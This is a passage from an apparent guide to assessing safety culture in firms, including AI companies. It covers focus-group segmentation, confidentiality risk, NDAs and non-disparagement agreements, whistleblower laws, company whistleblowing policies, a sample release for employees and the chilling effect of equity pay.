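Groups are still worth holding because people react to each other. Baillie, in *Exchanging focus groups for individual interviews when collecting qualitative data*, explains that this interaction produces a different kind of evidence from a conversation with a researcher. If one technician says that the crew started skipping checks last winter, and another replies that it began under the previous foreman, the assessor learns something that neither might have mentioned alone. Kaplowitz also concluded that focus groups and individual interviews complement each other. An assessor can use groups to learn what is normal at a site and what people openly disagree about, and private interviews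 to ask who did what.

### Dividing groups by rank

Segmentation means grouping focus group participants by a trait that affects what they will say, most often rank. It is the main protection against deference. ONR's inspectors used it in 2020, when they gave each rank or role its own group.

A manager who sits in on a focus group can discourage candor even if he only listens, because employees worry mainly about what he will hear. If the technician's manager is in the room, her chance of being identified rises from 25% to 100%, and her expected loss from reprisal rises from $5,000 to $20,000. She and the other participants will also watch his face, and if he frowns at the first complaint, they may not raise another.

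Managers can also be less candid in groups of mixed rank. A foreman who thinks the schedule is unsafe may not want to say so in front of his crew when he is responsible for making them follow it.

In a hypothetical plan for a 400-person engineering firm, the assessor divides the workforce into four segments and holds three focus groups of six people in each, for a total of 72 participants.

| Segment | Employees | Participants | Share taking part |
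|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians and engineers | 280 | 18 | 6% |
| First-line supervisors | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| Managers | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| Safety and quality staff | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| Whole firm | 400 | 72 | 18% |

Holding three groups in each segment lets the assessor see whether a complaint recurs among people who haven't heard each other. With only one group, the assessor couldn't tell whether the complaint was typical of that rank or came from one forceful person. At 90 minutes each, the 12 groups take 18 hours, plus preparation and analysis.

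EFCOG would instead allocate groups in proportion to the workforce, so technicians and engineers, who make up 70% of it, would get about eight of the 12. That gives a better picture of the largest segment but leaves only about one group each for managers and safety staff. Having an equal number of groups for each rank makes comparison easier, and a gap between managers' and technicians' beliefs is often an important finding.

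The disadvantage is that the assessor can't simply add up the answers. Suppose that nine of the 18 technicians and engineers write on a card that they have seen someone skip a check, and so do three of the 18 participants from each of the other three segments. That is 18 of 72 participants, or 25%. Weighting each segment by its real size raises the figure to 40%, because the technicians and engineers represent far more people. Even the weighted figure is rough, because only 18 people from each segment took part.

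Small segments also cause practical problems. At EFCOG's rate of twelve invitations for eight participants, the assessor would have to invite 27 of the 30 managers to fill three groups of six. Such a small pool also increases the risk of deductive disclosure. If some of the managers report to others, the assessor should interview the more senior ones alone.

The assessor must also decide whether members of a group should come from the same crew. A single crew can discuss the valve checks in detail, but its members may all be implicated, and any of them could suffer if one talks. People from different crews have less to fear from each other but may be unwilling to criticise their own crew in front of outsiders. With three groups in a segment, the assessor can draw two from a mixture of crews and one from a single crew, then check whether their accounts differ.

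### Firms with flat titles

Job titles are a poor basis for segmenting focus groups in firms where new and long-serving staff share the same title. Some AI companies call most of their engineers and researchers "member of technical staff", however long they have worked there. An assessor who relies on the staff list would put them all in one segment, although some can end an argument by giving their opinion.

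Status in such firms may depend on how long someone has been there, whether they are close to the founders, and how prestigious their team is. An engineer who joined when the company had 20 employees may manage no one but still get an answer when she messages the chief executive at midnight. A new colleague who criticises a launch in front of her may worry about what she will tell the chief executive.

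Prominent people can also give everyone else a false idea of what the group thinks. Miller describes research at Vassar, then a distinctly liberal college, where students overestimated how liberal their fellow students were. The researcher attributed this to the most liberal students and staff also being the most conspicuous. A company with a strong sense of mission could have the same problem if its most enthusiastic employees do most of the talking. Public agreement may not reflect private opinion either. Most of OpenAI's staff signed the November 2023 letter threatening a mass departure, but colleagues could see who had signed, so we can't tell from the letter how many would have signed in private.

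An assessor can find out who has informal status by asking employees privately, "Whose opinion would make you think twice before disagreeing in a meeting?" Suppose 60 people each name up to three colleagues, and eight names account for half the answers. The assessor can then interview those eight individually and leave them out of the groups. Nobody should tell the eight why, and the assessor should destroy the list afterwards because it shows whom employees are afraid to contradict.

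Start dates, team membership and regular meetings with the founders are easier to check but miss some influential people. Dividing people by every factor at once also takes too many participants. Splitting a firm in two by each of tenure, closeness to the founders and team prestige produces eight segments, and three groups of six in each would require 144 people, more than a third of a 400-person firm. It is usually better to pick the division that employees mention most often and cover the rest in private interviews.

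Even a group of equals may contain rivals. Two researchers with the same title and start date may be competing for the same promotion, and each may wonder how the other will use a careless remark.

### What other participants may repeat

An assessor who promises confidentiality can't guarantee that the other participants in a focus group will respect it. Suppose a technician is in a group of eight, and each of her seven colleagues has a 3% chance of repeating a particular remark she makes. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them repeats it is 1 − 0.97⁷, or about 19%, more than six times the risk from any one colleague.

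A smaller group helps only a little. With five colleagues instead of seven, the chance that at least one of them talks is still about 14%. If each of the seven had a 10% chance of talking, it would be 52%. A colleague may also talk without malice, by telling a friend on another crew a story he found interesting.

If a colleague repeats a participant's remark, it may never reach her manager, or it may reach him without her name. But suppose every repeated remark did reach him with her name attached. She goes quiet once the risk of that passes 7.5%, so she would keep speaking only if each of her seven colleagues had no more than about a 1% chance of repeating what she said.

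The moderator can start by asking everyone to agree not to repeat what others say. This probably helps, since people who have just given their word may be more careful, but the assessor can't enforce it. The moderator could honestly say, "I won't tell anyone who said what. I'm asking all of you to do the same, but I can't guarantee that everyone will. If there's something you wouldn't want repeated, please tell me privately." This will make some people more guarded in the group, but it also gives the technician a reason to save her account of the two signatures for a safer setting.

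### How a moderator can get more candid answers

Moderators can use several techniques during a session, and the order matters because the first speaker's influence is hard to undo.

The session should begin with written answers, before any discussion. The moderator hands out identical cards and asks, for example, whether participants have seen someone skip a required check in the past year. Tick boxes are better than sentences because colleagues may recognise handwriting. When students in a version of Asch's conformity experiment wrote their answers, wrong answers fell to about a third of the usual rate, even though the students had already heard the majority's answers. The benefit could be larger when people write before anyone has spoken, because they have no majority to follow yet, but Asch didn't test this.

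Reading out the totals can correct pluralistic ignorance. If four of six people tick "yes", each of the four learns that three others gave the same answer. But if only one does, the other five may start guessing who it was. A safer method is to collect cards from several groups and announce the combined figure, such as "11 of the 30 people we've asked so far". The first groups meet before there is a combined figure, so the moderator may want to hold a short second session with them.

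When the discussion starts, the moderator should ask the most junior or newest members to speak first, so that they don't have to contradict someone more senior who has already given an opinion. The evidence for this is indirect. In Asch's experiments, subjects always answered after most of the majority, and a subject who had anyone on his side was almost always independent. The experiments don't show what happens when the least powerful person speaks first. She may guess what the senior people think and adjust her answer to fit, or resent having to go first. It helps to ask her something easy, such as what happened on her last shift, before asking for criticism.

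The moderator also has to protect the first person who dissents. Asch's subjects began conforming again when an ally joined the majority, so a moderator who cross-examines the first critic until she backs down may silence everyone who agreed with her. A better response is to thank her and ask the others, "Has anyone seen this happen, or seen it go differently?" The moderator shouldn't plant an ally in the group, as Asch did, since employees who discovered the trick would have no reason to trust the assessor again.

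Once people are talking, the moderator can move on to hypothetical cases, for example, "A technician at another plant finds that her crew has signed for checks it didn't do. If she worked here, what would happen when she told someone?" Participants can describe how their own managers would react without accusing anyone or admitting anything. They may also correct each other, which shows where opinions differ.

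This technique has weaker support than written answers. Participants may describe what they think others would do, and people are often wrong about that. *COVID-19, normative attitudes and pluralistic ignorance in employer-employee relationships* compared the opinions of 4,609 respondents with what they thought most employees believed about issues such as working from home. The two differed on all five questions, among supervisors as well as other employees, although some of the gaps were tiny. If a group says that "most people here would keep quiet", the assessor has learned what the group expects of colleagues but still needs to ask what each person has done.

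The moderator should ask in a private follow-up, seeing every participant alone for about ten minutes after the session. If only some stay behind, the others will notice who they are. For the 72 participants in the plan above, this adds 12 hours. Kaplowitz's results are the best evidence that people will raise things alone that they avoid in a group, although he compared different people in the two settings.

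In Asch's interviews, every subject who had given in to the group underestimated how often he had done it. Asking "Did you feel able to speak freely?" will therefore probably produce too many yeses. "What did someone say in there that didn't match what you've seen?" is harder to answer with a polite yes. If the technician kept quiet while a colleague insisted that the crew does every check, she can now tell the assessor privately about the eleven it missed in March.

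## Nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements

Even in a private interview, an employee may worry about a contract she signed when she was hired. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) forbids her to reveal information her employer treats as confidential. A non-disparagement agreement forbids her to criticise the employer, even if the criticism reveals nothing confidential. Companies often put both in the same document, and people confuse them. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, for example, uses "NDA" for a clause that bans criticism.

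Employees also have obligations outside these two contracts. Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It can bind employees who signed nothing. Employers also set their own information policies, such as a ban on talking to journalists without approval. An employee who breaks one usually risks discipline or dismissal rather than a lawsuit, so the policy loses most of its force once they leave.

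In a hypothetical example, an engineer at an AI company knows that the company shortened its safety tests before a launch. The table shows roughly how typical contracts would apply to four things she could tell an assessor.

| Her statement | NDA | Non-disparagement agreement | Trade secret law |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We cut the tests from six weeks to nine days." | Probably forbids it | Probably forbids it | Probably allows it |
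| "My director brushes off anyone who raises a risk." | Unclear | Forbids it | Allows it |
| "The safety team is excellent and has 14 people." | May forbid it | Allows it | Probably allows it |
| "This wording gets past the safety filter." | Forbids it | Unclear | Unclear |

The remark about the director is what a safety culture assessor most wants to hear, and it contains no technical secret. It is also true, which would defend the engineer against a libel claim, but many non-disparagement agreements forbid true criticism as well as false.

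### How a contract silences people beyond its terms

NDAs often define confidential information as nearly everything about the business that isn't public. Taken literally, such a contract would stop an engineer from telling an assessor what people discuss at the Monday meeting. The company probably doesn't intend that, and a court might well refuse to enforce it, but she has to guess what she is actually allowed to say.

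It is hard for an employee to find out whether her NDA lets her mention shortened tests. If she asks the company's lawyers, they learn what she is thinking of revealing. Her own lawyer would keep the question private but would charge for the advice, and she may not be sure that the NDA lets her describe the tests even to a lawyer. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports employees of AI companies, runs a service for people in this position. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) describes how insiders can use it to ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. The experts can discuss whether a concern is serious, but a general answer can't settle what a particular contract allows.

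The engineer also bears the risk of guessing wrong. Suppose she is 90% sure that her contract allows her answer. If it doesn't, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the company will find out and sue, which would cost her $400,000. Her expected loss is 0.10 × 0.10 × $400,000, or $4,000. That is twice what the technician in the earlier example expected to gain by reporting the valve checks, and it is in addition to any fear of losing her job. The company risks much less by writing the clause too broadly, because a court will usually just decline to enforce part of it.

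Some companies enforce these agreements. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, describes the case of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook who wrote a critical memoir. Meta, Facebook's parent company, claimed that she had broken a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Five critical answers to an assessor could cost $250,000 if an arbitrator counted each as a separate breach. Other Meta employees can work out what a similar clause might cost them.

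### Protests at AI companies

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", objecting that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking up about the dangers they saw. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection, because those laws cover people who report violations, and the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who then worked at OpenAI. A few weeks earlier, the press had revealed that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose their vested equity if they criticised the company.

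The letter's signatories asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to stop retaliating against people who go public after other channels fail. They also asked companies to build a culture of open criticism and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. An outside assessor could serve as that organisation. The signatories accepted that companies could keep protecting their trade secrets. Because the thirteen signatories volunteered, we can't infer how many of their colleagues agreed, but their demands were specific enough for a company to accept or refuse.

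Staff at Google DeepMind's London office made a similar complaint in November 2026, which the Washington Post reported on 3 November. Two researchers had resigned in October over the company's military work, which led colleagues to check their own contracts, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). One of the two, research engineer Sofia Liguori, told the BBC that she was in principle forbidden to criticise Google for the rest of her life but had decided to do so anyway. Other employees found the same clause in their contracts. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens joined an internal discussion of it, some referring to Orwell's *1984*.

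In response, a Google executive told staff that the company doesn't enforce the restriction against former employees, and Google has removed the post-employment part from new hires' contracts. The employees want it to change existing contracts, but it has not done so. A spokesperson said that Google had always encouraged "an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", and the company pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) adds that nobody has disclosed how many people the lifetime restriction covers.

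An assurance like Google's gives former employees some protection, because one whom Google sued could show a court that an executive had told staff this would not happen. But a later executive might take a different view, and the assurance as reported covers only former employees, while an assessor mostly interviews current ones. One employee told the Post that if the clause isn't enforceable, "then the reason is to basically intimidate people." A more innocent explanation is that large companies copy old clauses from one contract to the next without anyone thinking about them. That would explain why the clause was there, but not why it should stay in the old contracts once Google had dropped it from the new ones.

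The two employees who spoke to the Post did so anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Even if Google deleted the clause, they would still fear what it might do to them as current staff.

### What the law lets employees say, and to whom

Several laws override NDAs and non-disparagement agreements, but each law protects only certain people who speak about certain subjects to certain recipients.

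| Law | Whom it protects | Subject | Recipients that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 (US) | Any individual | Possible violations of securities law | Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission |
| Trade secret immunity, 18 USC 1833 (US) | Employees, contractors and consultants | Suspected violations of any law | Government officials and lawyers, in confidence; courts, under seal |
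| National Labor Relations Act (US) | Most private-sector employees, but not supervisors or managers | Pay and working conditions, when employees act together | Colleagues, unions, the labour board and, within limits, outsiders |
| SB 53 (California) | Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents at frontier AI developers | Catastrophic dangers; violations of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with power to investigate or fix the problem |
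| Whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act (EU) | Current, former and prospective workers, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders and people who help them | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer's reporting channel and public authorities; the public, under conditions |

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting its staff about a possible securities violation. Gitau and colleagues point out that a contract can break this rule even if it never stopped anyone from reporting. The SEC has repeatedly used the rule against overbroad agreements, including those of private companies. But the rule would apply to the engineer's shortened tests only if they were also a securities matter, for instance because the company told investors that it always tests for six weeks.

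The trade secret immunity, which dates from 2016, shields people from liability under trade secret law, but it is less clear whether it also defeats a claim for breach of contract. Employers are supposed to mention the immunity in any agreement with an employee about confidential information. An employer that leaves it out can't recover punitive damages or legal fees if it later sues that employee under the federal trade secret law.

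US labour law covers employees' own conditions of work, even in workplaces without a union. The Future of Life Institute notes that the National Labor Relations Board found some of Meta's confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses illegal. Engineers who jointly complain about working eighty hours a week to meet a launch date have a good claim to protection, but an engineer who objects on her own that the product endangers the public has a much weaker one.

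SB 53 was written with AI developers in mind. Sayidali and colleagues criticise it for protecting warnings only about "catastrophic" risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. That is a high bar for an employee who has noticed an early sign of trouble. However, the act also protects employees who report violations of its own requirements. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing risks and provides for fines of up to $1 million if they violate it (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). If the engineer's company published a promise to test for six weeks, she may be able to report the nine-day test without arguing that anyone could die. But she would have to be one of the employees responsible for handling safety incidents, so a salesperson who overheard the same news would not qualify.

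Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on what the company is doing about their reports. These requirements address the belief that reporting is futile as well as the fear of reporting.

The European directive protects the widest range of people, and since 2 August 2026 it has covered reports about breaches of the AI Act. Employees can't sign away its protections. An employer can't hold them liable for revealing confidential information if they reasonably believe that revealing it is necessary to expose a breach. Employees may go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if the employees have good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. The directive works through the laws of each member state, so a researcher in San Francisco probably can't rely on it.

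London staff can't either, because Britain has left the EU. Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term that would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as a report that someone's health or safety is in danger. A worker can make these disclosures to the employer, a lawyer or an official regulator, and to others only under stricter conditions. Radar Digital notes that the Act doesn't protect all public criticism. A DeepMind researcher who objects to military contracts on moral grounds might not be protected.

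### Whether an assessor invited by the company counts

Suppose the company hires a private firm to assess its safety culture, and the engineer tells the assessor that her director cut the tests to nine days without informing the board. U.S. whistleblower laws probably would not protect her.

The assessor doesn't work for the SEC, isn't a government official and usually isn't a lawyer, and he is there to judge a culture rather than investigate a suspected crime. SB 53 covers reports to the engineer's superiors and certain colleagues, but not to an outside consultant. Labour law is the most flexible about recipients, and a group of employees who describe their exhausting schedule to an assessor may well be acting together over working conditions. But labour law would not clearly protect the engineer's remark about the tests, and it would not protect her director at all.

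Whether European law covers reports to an assessor depends on how the company sets up the assessment. The EU directive allows an outside firm to operate a company's internal reporting channel. If the company appoints the assessor to do so, a report to the assessor of a breach of the AI Act counts as an internal report. The assessor's firm would then have to acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months, which is more than most assessors agree to do. In Britain, when an employer's own procedure authorises workers to raise concerns with an outsider, the law treats a qualifying disclosure to that outsider as if the worker had made it to the employer. A British company could therefore extend this rule to the assessor simply by naming the assessor in its whistleblowing procedure. Neither route covers the many comments about a company's culture that don't amount to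 a breach or a danger.

The engineer could also argue that a company can't reasonably object to staff answering an assessor's questions if it invited him and encouraged them to talk to him. A court might agree that the invitation was permission to speak, but she can't tell how far the permission goes. It may cover her opinion of the company's meetings but not the length of the tests.

The engineer could tell the same facts to an assessor from a public body, such as a federal agency or the EU's AI Office, with much more protection, provided the facts fall within the relevant law. A private assessor who hears of something serious can tell her about this protection. He might give every interviewee a card listing the recipients the law recognises, so that anyone who needs legal protection can report to one of them as well as to him.

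### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would fill some of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties, and it went to the Senate's labour committee. As far as public records show, it had not become law as of December 2026, and PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still lists it in committee.

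The bill may have its best chance of passing as part of another law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In August, Sayidali and colleagues described the amendment as still pending. Congress often finishes the defence bill in December, so the amendment's status could change quickly. In the House, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, also has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers.

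Grassley's bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law or "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security. Protected reports could go to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to investigate, a regulator or law enforcement agency, or Congress. An employee who suffered retaliation would have to show only that her report contributed to the retaliation, and could get her job back with double back pay. The company could not enforce an NDA against her for a protected report.

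Gitau and colleagues support the bill but identify several weaknesses. One is that it applies to a danger only if the company has failed to respond appropriately. The engineer would have to prove both that the nine-day test was dangerous and that the company's response was inadequate. The company could point to almost any response, such as a meeting where somebody promised to look into it.

Another weakness is that the bill deals with NDAs only after someone has spoken. An employee who wrongly believes her contract forbids a report won't make one, so the bill never protects her. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to copy the SEC's approach and make it illegal to impose or maintain a contract that employees could reasonably read as a ban on reporting. This would give the company, rather than the employee, a reason to worry about vague wording. They also want the bill to protect people who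 go public after other channels have failed, and employees of outside organisations that evaluate AI models.

Even with all the amendments, the bill would not cover most conversations with a private assessor. It is meant for employees who have found a specific danger and want to report it, and an assessor asks mostly about ordinary habits.

### What companies promise in their published policies

Companies can promise more than the law requires. For the July 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute rated nine companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 points, including whether the company explicitly states that NDAs and non-disparagement agreements can't prevent whistleblowing about safety.

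| Company | Has it published the policy? | Overall quality | Exception to NDAs and non-disparagement agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for breaches of its safety framework | 5.7 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | No, only a code of conduct | 5.6 | 9 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 5.4 | 7 |
| Meta | No, only a summary in its code of conduct | 4.7 | 0 |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No, only a code of ethics | 0.5 | 0 |
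| Mistral | No | 0.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | No | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | No | 0 | 0 |

The Future of Life Institute gave no points where it found no information, so a zero may mean that a company keeps its policy private. Z.ai, for instance, skipped this part of the institute's company survey. Some of the higher scores also depend on companies' own answers to that survey. A policy disclosed only to the graders is less useful to employees than one they can read.

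Google's score of 9 for exceptions to NDAs and its London staff's complaints about their contracts four months later can both be accurate, although they seem to conflict. Google may tell employees that no contract prevents them from reporting a safety concern through the proper channels, and still forbid them by contract to criticise the company anywhere else. An employee who has read both documents then has to decide whether talking to an assessor counts as reporting a concern or criticising the company.

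OpenAI's answers contain a similar difficulty. The institute's question mentioned regulators, journalists and civil society groups, and OpenAI answered that its policy broadly protects disclosures to outsiders. It added that the policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies that enforce laws, a category that doesn't include private assessors.

None of the nine companies scored any points for measuring how well its system works, or for checking during the year after an investigation whether the person who reported had suffered for it. Employees therefore can't see how earlier whistleblowers fared. This matters because a company can undermine a reasonable policy, as the institute thought Meta had done by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

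Published safety frameworks are not reassuring either about how companies govern themselves. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk governance, which includes risk culture, was 20%. They caution that written commitments may not match what companies do. Even a company with a poor framework may therefore treat its critics well.

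### Why employers want secrecy

AI companies have good reasons for some of their secrecy. A training method that took a hundred people a year to develop may fit into a few sentences, and a competitor who heard them would avoid most of that work. Details of how a company guards its models could help someone steal them. An employee who describes exactly how to get past a safety filter, or a model's output about making a pathogen, could help someone do harm. An assessor's notes are a convenient target for anyone who wants such information, because they collect many people's knowledge in one place, probably with weaker security than the company's.

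These are strong arguments for NDAs, but they hardly support non-disparagement agreements. A statement like "My director brushes off anyone who raises a risk" contains nothing a competitor or a terrorist could use. Employers argue instead that a manager whom a former colleague attacks in public often can't reply without revealing personal information, and that a company that pays someone generously to settle a dispute wants the dispute to end. These arguments have some force when the criticism is public, but little when it is made to an assessor who can ask the manager for his side and has promised not to name anyone.

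An assessor also rarely needs the dangerous details. He needs to know that an employee found a way past the filter on Tuesday and told her director, and that the company launched the product on Thursday, but not the wording that got past the filter. When the seriousness of a complaint depends on a technical detail, the company can let one qualified member of the assessor's team examine it on the premises without taking notes away.

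### A written release

A company can protect its secrets and still let employees talk by signing a release before the interviews start. In the release, the company gives up its right to enforce its contracts and policies against employees for what they tell a named assessor about named subjects, except for a few kinds of detail. The wording below is a sketch that a lawyer should adapt to the company's contracts and local law.

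| Clause | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Assessor | "You may talk to the five people from the assessment firm listed below." |
| Subjects | "You may tell them anything about how we handle safety, including facts that aren't public and criticism of the company or its managers." |
| Exclusions | "Please leave out source code, model weights, the technical details of training methods, classified information, and instructions for defeating our security or safeguards or for making a weapon." |
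| Priority | "This release overrides every NDA, non-disparagement agreement and company policy that would otherwise stop you, whenever you signed it." |
| Mistakes | "If you reveal an excluded detail by accident, the assessor will delete it and we will take no action against you." |
| Publication | "If the assessor publishes something you said, we will not treat it as a disclosure or criticism by you." |
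| Permission | "You don't need to ask or tell anyone here before or after you talk to the assessor." |
| Consequences | "We will not sue, discipline or dismiss you, or reduce your pay or equity, for anything this release allows." |
| Duration | "This release also applies after you leave. We can't withdraw it for anything you have already said." |
| Other rights | "Nothing here limits your right to talk to a regulator, a lawyer or anyone else the law protects." |

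A senior officer with authority to bind the company and its subsidiaries should sign the release. The release should also state that employees can rely on it in court, since otherwise only the assessor might be able to enforce it.

The exclusions need the most care. A short list of specific kinds of detail lets an engineer decide for herself what she may say. A company's lawyers will be tempted to add "and other commercially sensitive information", but that covers nearly everything an assessor would ask about, even the length of a safety test, and would leave her unsure again what she may say. The company can test a draft by giving it to a few employees along with some of the assessor's questions. The draft is too vague if they can't tell within a couple of minutes whether they may answer a question like "What happened the last time someone asked to delay a launch?"

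The clause on mistakes matters because technical people often explain a problem by describing how the system works. Without it, the engineer would have to check every sentence before saying it, and would probably leave out harmless details to be safe. Someone might abuse the clause by revealing a secret on purpose and calling it an accident. The risk is small if the assessor's team must keep such details secret, and the company can limit the clause to honest mistakes.

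The publication clause covers private remarks that later appear in a published report. A manager might recognise the engineer's phrasing in the report, and without the clause, the company could argue that she had disparaged it in public through the assessor.

A release can't bind a customer or a government whose secrets the company holds under a separate contract. It allows people to speak but doesn't excuse what they did, so the technician who signed for two valve checks would still need immunity. It also doesn't stop a director who reads the report from giving the engineer duller work without mentioning her interview.

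A company that already means to let its employees speak gives up little by signing, and Google has shown that a large AI developer can at least rewrite its contracts for new hires. If a company refuses, the assessor should ask which clause it objects to. The company may have a sound reason to add another category of technical detail to the list of exclusions, and the two sides can usually agree on wording. If it objects to letting employees criticise managers, the assessor should report that objection alongside whatever the employees did say.

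## Equity pay, secrecy and a small labour market

A release like that keeps a company from using its contracts against an engineer who talks to an assessor, but most of her wealth may still be in the company's shares.

### How equity pay works

Technology companies often pay staff partly in equity, which means shares, options to buy shares at a fixed price, or units that work much like shares. The company grants an amount when someone joins, and the employee earns it gradually, typically over four years. The part already earned is called vested equity.

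An employee of a private company usually can't sell her vested equity whenever she likes. She has to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy shares from employees at a set price. One in December 2024 let roughly 400 current and former OpenAI employees sell to the Japanese investor SoftBank at $210 a share (Goldman, 2024). Suppose an engineer had received 10,000 shares two years earlier and half had vested. At that price, her 5,000 vested shares would be worth $1.05 million, but she could sell them only if the company held a tender offer and let her take part.

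Equity can discourage candor in three ways. The company may be able to take back an engineer's equity or block her from selling it, which lets it threaten her with a very large loss. Even if nobody punishes her, her own wealth falls if her criticism gets out and harms the company. Her colleagues' wealth falls too, so she may keep quiet out of loyalty or to avoid their anger.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) puts the average stake of its roughly 5,300 employees at about $43.9 million, before tax and the cost of exercising options. Early hires pull that average up. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) counts at least 400 of them with $100 million or more. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) includes an estimate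 of 600 at that level and up to 2,800 employees above $10 million, which would put the typical stake nearer $10 million.

An employee with $10 million in shares loses $100,000 if the price falls 1%, as much as the technician with the unchecked valves stood to lose if her manager punished her. But one interview rarely moves a share price. If the employee thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that her answers will leak and cause a 1% fall, her own expected loss is $100, while the expected loss for all the staff together is more than $2 million. Self-interest gives her little reason to protect the share price, but loyalty may give her a strong one, which a promise of confidentiality does not remove.

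### OpenAI's exit agreements

For years OpenAI threatened to take back departing employees' equity. Piper (2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that these employees received an agreement forbidding them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and later broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

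Leaked documents later showed that OpenAI's termination letter gave people 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their units, but in at least two cases the exit papers expired after seven days. When one former employee hired a lawyer and declined to sign, OpenAI instead told him that people who didn't sign could not take part in future tender offers. He would keep his units but might never be able to sell them. The documents also let OpenAI reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion", so current employees could lose several years' pay if they were dismissed.

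Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, resigned in spring 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, and he has said it was about 85% of his family's net worth.

The company reversed its policy within a week of the first report:

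| Date in May 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 | Piper's article appears in Vox, a news site. OpenAI responds that it has never cancelled anyone's vested equity and won't if people decline to sign. |
| 18 | Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledges the clause, apologises and says he had not known about it. |
| 22 | Vox publishes leaked documents. |
| 23 | OpenAI writes to former employees that it will not cancel vested units, whether or not they signed. |

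Gizmodo reported that the leaked documents carried the signatures of Altman and other senior executives. The signatures cast doubt on Altman's statement that he had not known, although executives do sign documents without reading every clause.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI released most former employees from the ban on criticising it, except where OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise the employee. It also removed the clause from its standard exit papers. In June 2024 CNBC reported that OpenAI would let current and former employees take part in tender offers on equal terms. As far as is publicly known, these terms still apply in December 2026. They are much better than the old ones, but OpenAI still decides when anyone can sell while it stays private. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead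 of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was aiming to go public soon.

Former employees are often the best witnesses to a company's culture, because they know it well and their managers no longer control their pay. The old agreements would have misled an assessor who approached them. If an assessor had written to twenty former OpenAI staff in 2023, all of them might have politely declined, unable to explain why without breaking the agreement, and the assessor might reasonably have concluded that they had little to say.

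### What the threat does to the employee's choice

The table applies the model of the technician's decision to a departing researcher with $2 million in vested equity. The percentages are invented.

| Situation | Chance of being identified | Chance of losing the equity if identified | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticises the company publicly and believes the threat | 100% | 100% | $2,000,000 |
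| Criticises it publicly but suspects a bluff | 100% | 25% | $500,000 |
| Talks to an assessor in confidence, still suspecting a bluff | 10% | 25% | $50,000 |
| Talks to an assessor after the company has withdrawn the threat | 10% | 2% | $4,000 |

A threat this large can silence people even if the company never carries it out. So OpenAI's statement that it never cancelled anyone's equity, while possibly true, makes little difference to the first three rows.

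Withdrawing the threat helps a great deal, but a researcher who still puts the risk at 2% faces an expected loss of $4,000. If she expected to gain no more from speaking than the technician's $2,000, she would still keep quiet unless the company brought her estimate below 1%. An emailed promise may not be enough, but a binding amendment to the equity documents, which she could show to her own lawyer, has a better chance.

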